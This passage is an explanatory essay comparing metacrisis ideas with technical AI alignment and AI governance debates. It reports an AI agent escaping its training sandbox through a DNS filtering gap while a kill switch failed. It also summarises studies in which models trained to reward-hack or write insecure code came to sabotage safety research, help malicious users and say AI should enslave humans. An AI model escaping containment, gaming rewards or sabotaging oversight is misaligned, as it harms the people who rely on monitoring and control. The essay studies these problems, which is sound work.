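In a later conversation with Vervaeke and Dempsey, Pascal said that reuniting art, religion and knowledge is too complex for any rational individual, and that people would need collaborative and artificial intelligence to manage it. His example was the website test that asks users to pick out the pictures with buses, which also helps to train AI. If such a test asked which pictures strike people as holy, an automated system could learn from hundreds of thousands of answers what people tend to experience as sacred. Dempsey found the idea disconcerting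 and thought that the individual and idiosyncratic side of symbols would get lost. Pascal replied that automation could play a role without taking over. Vervaeke pointed out that corporations already use such methods. Advertisers, for example, want to predict which image will move the most people.

Dempsey had also built a wiki where people could create sacred imagery together, but struggled to get enough of them to join. Pascal suspected that wiki contributors miss the immediacy of making something with others who are present.

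### Does AI improve group deliberation?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement for the whole group to endorse, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The advantage was modest, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. A group can also agree on a mistaken conclusion.

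People would also have to be willing to join deliberations that use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. They randomly assigned each person to read about a deliberation in which either AI or humans carried out tasks such as moderating the discussion. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion, though the effect was weaker among people who already saw AI as beneficial. An assembly that relied on AI might therefore attract mostly people who already favor AI and miss some of the people whose disagreement it most needed to hear.

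## Where does this view part from technical alignment?

Voting tools, deliberation and personal development change the people around an AI system, whereas technical alignment changes the system itself. In *Ant aligned humans*, Conitzer deliberately defines alignment narrowly, as directing an AI to act in ways favourable to us when it wouldn't do so by default. This definition excludes most of what metacrisis writers recommend, as well as persuading everyone not to build superintelligence yet.

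### How technical alignment works

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it many abilities but no settled purpose. Developers then train it toward the behaviour they want. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their preferences to give each answer a score, *r*. The method models the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores two points higher than B, people should choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) developed this approach on video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and others later applied it to chatbots.

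The score may be a poor stand-in for what people want. If raters like confident answers, for instance, the model learns to be confident even when it is wrong. Even if the score does reflect what people want, the model may learn a habit that happened to earn high marks in training, and then behave differently in a new situation. Researchers call this bad generalisation, which is hard to spot because the model looks fine until circumstances change.

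Laboratories therefore add checks. They try to provoke bad behaviour before release (red-teaming), study the model's internal computations (interpretability), and monitor what it writes and does. They also restrict what it can reach (containment), which can limit the damage even if the model's aims are wrong.

### Two guests on the alignment problem

Pascal discussed the alignment problem with John Vervaeke in July 2023. According to the notes to The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #5* ("Silicon Sages"), the announcements about language models dismayed Vervaeke, but he distrusts both apocalyptic and utopian claims and expects theology to become central again. The notes mention that he discusses the best ways to mitigate the alignment problem but don't list them.

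They also link to Vervaeke's video essay *AI: The Coming Thresholds and the Path We Must Take*. In it he argues, roughly, that people should try to make machines that care about truth and work to overcome their own self-deception. We would raise these machines somewhat as we raise children, instead of giving them a list of values. In *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, he recommends *Mentoring the Machines*, the book he wrote with Sean Coyne.

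This proposal is about the machine, so it is closer to technical alignment than most ideas in Pascal's circle. It also faces the same technical problem, because training that rewards signs of caring about truth may produce a model that only shows the signs. And a machine that did care about truth might not care about us, just as some human scientists have pursued knowledge through cruel experiments.

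Jim Rutt, a former chief executive of Network Solutions, is a leading figure in Game B, a movement that looks for a successor to today's competitive social order. The notes to *THE SOUL OF A.I. #7 w/ Jim Rutt* mention the alignment problem and the seven challenges that AI is most likely to pose to civilisation, but don't name the seven. Rutt later interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *EP 327* of his own podcast. They discussed the idea that developers "grow" language models whose workings they don't understand, and why goodness is a narrow target. Besides these technical problems, they discussed banning the competitive race to superintelligence.

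Neither set of notes reports an opinion of Pascal's own about alignment. For a developed comparison one has to turn to other metacrisis writers.

### Four differences

The most careful comparison comes from Jonah Wilberg, who writes The Wider Angle. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, a talk based mainly on Schmachtenberger's ideas, asks what researchers on AI policy could learn from metacrisis theory. Extended to technical alignment, the contrast looks like this:

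| Question | Technical alignment | Metacrisis view |
|---|---|---|
| What is misaligned? | A model that departs from its developers' intentions | A civilisation that works against what people value |
| What causes the danger? | Poor training goals, bad generalisation, weak containment | Competition, bad incentives and the culture that supports them |
| What would reduce it? | Better training, testing, monitoring and containment | Different incentives, better collective decisions, cultural change |
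| What would count as success? | Good behaviour in use and in tests designed to make the model fail | A society that stops producing new catastrophic risks |

Wilberg goes through five ideas and finds that AI governance researchers already know the first three: that there are several catastrophic threats, that they have structural roots, and that AI is a prominent one. He thinks metacrisis theory adds the other two, the picture of civilisation as a misaligned system and the need for a third attractor. In his view, existing work on AI governance concentrates on avoiding catastrophe and should pay as much attention to avoiding authoritarian control.

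He asks alignment researchers, "Alignment to what?" A model that obeys one person perfectly doesn't ensure a good outcome, because that person may want something terrible. Nor does a model that follows current norms and institutions, if those institutions reward pollution or war. Wilberg therefore wants alignment to people's real values and to the biosphere. The question is good, but his answer is much harder to train into a model than obedience, because people disagree about what their real values are.

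In the *Metacrisis and AI governance* thread on the Second Renaissance forum, Robert Bunge, who teaches software students, questioned whether "civilization" is a system with clear boundaries. He also pointed out that calling it misaligned assumes some measure of proper alignment, and asked whether history offers any examples of an aligned civilization. Wilberg replied that he had also been hesitant about the word and had changed it to "global system" in the written version. The change helps with the question of boundaries but still leaves proper alignment without a measure.

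The written version, Wilberg's *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, does give Schmachtenberger's answer to the obvious objection that modern life has brought enormous progress. He argues that longer lives haven't brought a matching gain in quality of life, and that the usual accounts of progress leave out side effects, including new global risks. The point about risks is the stronger of the two, because a country can grow richer and healthier for seventy years while building weapons that could destroy it within hours.

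Wilberg also questions the idea of a single cause, and thinks the 14 examples of destructive competition in "Meditations on Moloch" don't share a common dynamic, as the essay suggests they do. Wilberg separates them into perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection, though some examples combine all three. The distinction matters because a tax might correct a bad incentive, but it won't end a race between two governments that answer to no common authority.

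### OpenAI's pause, read both ways

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an AI agent in training at OpenAI got onto the public internet on 20 September 2026. The agent was practising search tasks on an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

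A technical alignment researcher would mainly ask why the agent looked for a way out and why the barriers failed. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run. It relied on two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed.

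The planned repairs closely matched the fault. IANS reports that OpenAI intended to keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming of the system. Those steps test the barriers more than the agent's motives, and a more capable agent might find a gap nobody has thought to test.

The second reading applies the metacrisis idea to the case and is not a statement by Pascal. It raises the question of why a company was training an agent that could do this before it had effective barriers. The Wider Angle reports Schmachtenberger's answer, that a competitive market rewards AI companies for prioritizing moving first over safety and social impact. On this reading, a better filter removes one way an accident could happen, but companies are still under pressure to train the next agent.

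Events in August give this reading some support. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had argued days before, citing a 186-page risk report, that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Schmachtenberger would expect a rival to keep going, but Anthropic may also have been right about its safeguards, in which case we can learn little about competition from its decision.

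The metacrisis reading has a harder time explaining why OpenAI paused at all, since no company in a strict multipolar trap would slow down alone. Competition might permit short pauses, such as OpenAI's eleven days, but not long ones. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also announced that its largest planned training run of this kind would stay on hold until the company had "more evidence of alignment". If the metacrisis reading can explain a pause, a hold and a refusal to pause equally well, it doesn't explain much. It would be more useful if it predicted how long a company would wait while a rival pulled ahead.

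### Could a wise society build a dangerous model?

Good intentions don't determine how a model generalises. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

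For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on security. That copy didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in conditions closer to ordinary development. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.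 One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but cheating no longer led to other kinds of bad behaviour.

People found that remedy by running experiments on models, and neither a meditation teacher nor a wise legislator would have guessed it. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, likewise found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. Wisdom can't replace such experiments, though it is still useful because a patient society would leave more time for them.

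Metacrisis writers can reply that technical methods don't determine who uses AI or whether rivals slow down. A model that does exactly what its owner wants is more useful to a dictator than an unreliable one. Nielsen (2025), who is from outside the metacrisis circle, makes a related argument in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a machine escapes control, and that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Training on human preferences is a plausible example, because safety researchers helped develop it and it turned text predictors into products that companies raced to sell.

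Both sides have a point, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose ten laboratories each build a powerful system, and each has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, independently of the others. The chance that all ten avoid it is only about 60%. If better methods raise each laboratory's chance to 99%, the total rises to about 90%. Cutting the number of laboratories to two, without improving their methods, also raises it to about 90%. Real laboratories copy one another's methods and mistakes, so their chances are not independent, but neither kind of work makes the other unnecessary.

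### Gradual disempowerment

The two approaches come closest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who include AI safety researchers. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any machine seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over enough of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

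A government that gets its money from oil depends less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. AI could create a roughly similar danger by weakening that dependence in many countries at once, and the resulting losses of influence might reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that make it harder for those workers to regain influence.

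This is very close to Wilberg's picture of a misaligned global system, and he notes its similarity to research on "ecosystem alignment". But Kulveit and colleagues describe a specific mechanism and don't require a common spiritual or cultural root. They also suggest tracking how much influence people keep. This partly meets Bunge's objection, because we can tell whether people have less say than they had ten years ago without an example of a perfectly aligned civilisation.

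Their argument still depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy. Earlier machines destroyed many jobs but also created new ones, so human labour stayed valuable. If AI leaves important work that only people can do, or that people insist on having other people do, the effect could be much weaker.

### The argument with effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI safety. On its main forum, *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* asked why the community had paid so little attention to others who worry about existential risk. *What is integral altruism?* drew a fuller exchange. It introduced a network that wants to combine the two traditions, and Wilberg had given his talk in that network's speaker series.

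The founders value effective altruists' habit of isolating a problem from its surroundings. But they say this can hide how risks are entangled, so they also want people to put the problem back into context. They propose "moving at the speed of wisdom", which includes consulting the people affected before taking high-impact actions, and avoiding moves such as founding an AI laboratory and racing to take the lead.

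One critic, Tandena, objected that all of this widens the discussion without narrowing it to a choice. Tandena argued that measurements are always flawed and any commitment closes off other options, but that anyone who acts has to accept this. Euan McLean, one of the network's organisers, replied that people within it remain free to commit to a course of action, and that the aim is to have more approaches available and to choose between them according to the problem.

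Another critic, Elliot, asked what the metacrisis movement had achieved. McLean conceded that it had no wins yet by effective altruists' standards and was mostly in "diagnosis mode". He also said most or all of its discussion had ignored the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon, so its proposals tend to assume plenty of time. That assumption is a serious problem for a programme of cultural change, which might take a generation.

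Elliot also doubted any plan that relies on large parts of society behaving differently. He cited animal welfare, where campaigns persuaded companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens while other vegan activists were failing to win over individuals. McLean answered that no single project has to transform society, because many small efforts in roughly the same direction might add up. He thinks AI safety works the same way, through a mix of research, policy and advocacy.

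The comparison is fair, but researchers can test many parts of AI safety separately, such as whether a monitoring system catches an escaping agent. McLean mentions Perspectiva's "antidebates", which are meant to improve how groups reason together, and the science communicator Liv Boeree has adapted the format for AI safety. Researchers could test antidebates too, for instance by checking whether participants make more accurate forecasts about AI than people who attend an ordinary debate.
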